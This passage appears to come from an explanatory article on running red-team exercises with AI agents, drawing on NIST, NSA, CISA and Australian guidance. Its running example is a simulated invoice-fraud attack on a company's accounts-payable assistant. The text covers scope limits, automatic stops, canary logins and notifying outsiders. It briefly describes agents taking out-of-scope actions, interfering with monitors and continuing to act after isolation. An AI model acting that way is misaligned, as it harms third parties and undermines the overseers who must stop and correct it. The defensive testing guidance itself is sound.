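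The agencies also recommend telling agents the scope of their task and any rules of engagement. This is sensible for an agent that carries out attacks, but the team should not give the same instructions to the assistant under test, because they would reveal that an attack was coming. The team also has to enforce the limits through permissions and network controls, since the Australian guidance warns against depending on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards alone.

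NIST, NSA and CISA advise using AI systems for red-teaming only where out-of-scope actions couldn't harm critical systems, so the food manufacturer keeps its attacking agent on the copy. This makes the live exercise less adaptive, because an agent can revise a failed e-mail in seconds, while a person may need an hour. The team can partly make up for this by having the agent develop e-mails on the copy and then sending the best ones by hand.

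### Stopping a test and notifying people

Someone has to be able to stop a test at any moment, and some stops also have to be automatic. Participants in a NIST workshop in May warned that agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react, according to MeriTalk. The October practices include shutdown policies for unintended activity, failed controls and interference with the monitors, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

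An automatic stop can end the test just as it becomes informative. If software halts the test when the assistant makes an unexpected proposal, nobody learns whether the clerk would have approved it. The rules above reserve the automatic stop for events that could harm someone outside the test and send other surprises to the treasurer. The team can also save the copy's state when a run stops and continue later with tighter limits.

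ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* explains that an agent may still be able to act after a single machine is isolated, because it can work through several tools and services. In the accounts-payable system, switching off the assistant would not remove a proposal that was already in the change queue. The stop procedure also has to freeze the queue and cancel the assistant's passwords. The Australian guidance recommends testing emergency shutdowns, which the team can do before it sends the first attack without making the exercise less realistic.

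Decoys also take little effort to set up. The October practices recommend placing "canaries", such as a login that no legitimate task requires, outside the permitted area. Any use of one probably means that the agent has crossed the boundary or an outsider has got in, and the test should stop in either case.

After an incident, the agencies want the operator to rebuild the environment, check that the safeguards work and confirm that the improved controls would have caught the incident. The National Law Review gives replaying the incident as an example. A model may respond differently the second time, so a harmless rerun doesn't prove that the improved controls work. Sending the recorded tool requests straight to the controls is a more reliable way to check whether they block those requests.

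Who knows about the exercise in advance affects the result. A treasurer who knows can safely remove the false payment, but the exercise can no longer show whether the treasurer would have noticed it. The security staff who watch the mail gateway should preferably not know. The head of security does know, and can step in if the staff prepare to report the test to the police or block the real supplier.

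Outsiders affected by an accident need to hear about it quickly, including those whose systems were used only to reach another target. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach there, according to TechRadar. By then an affected organisation may have deleted the logs it needs to investigate.

The agencies also recommend a channel for outsiders to report problems. A supplier who received a stray test invoice would need a number to call, but printing one on the invoice would reveal the test to the clerk. The company can instead tell its switchboard to pass any call about a strange invoice to the lawyer, without explaining why.
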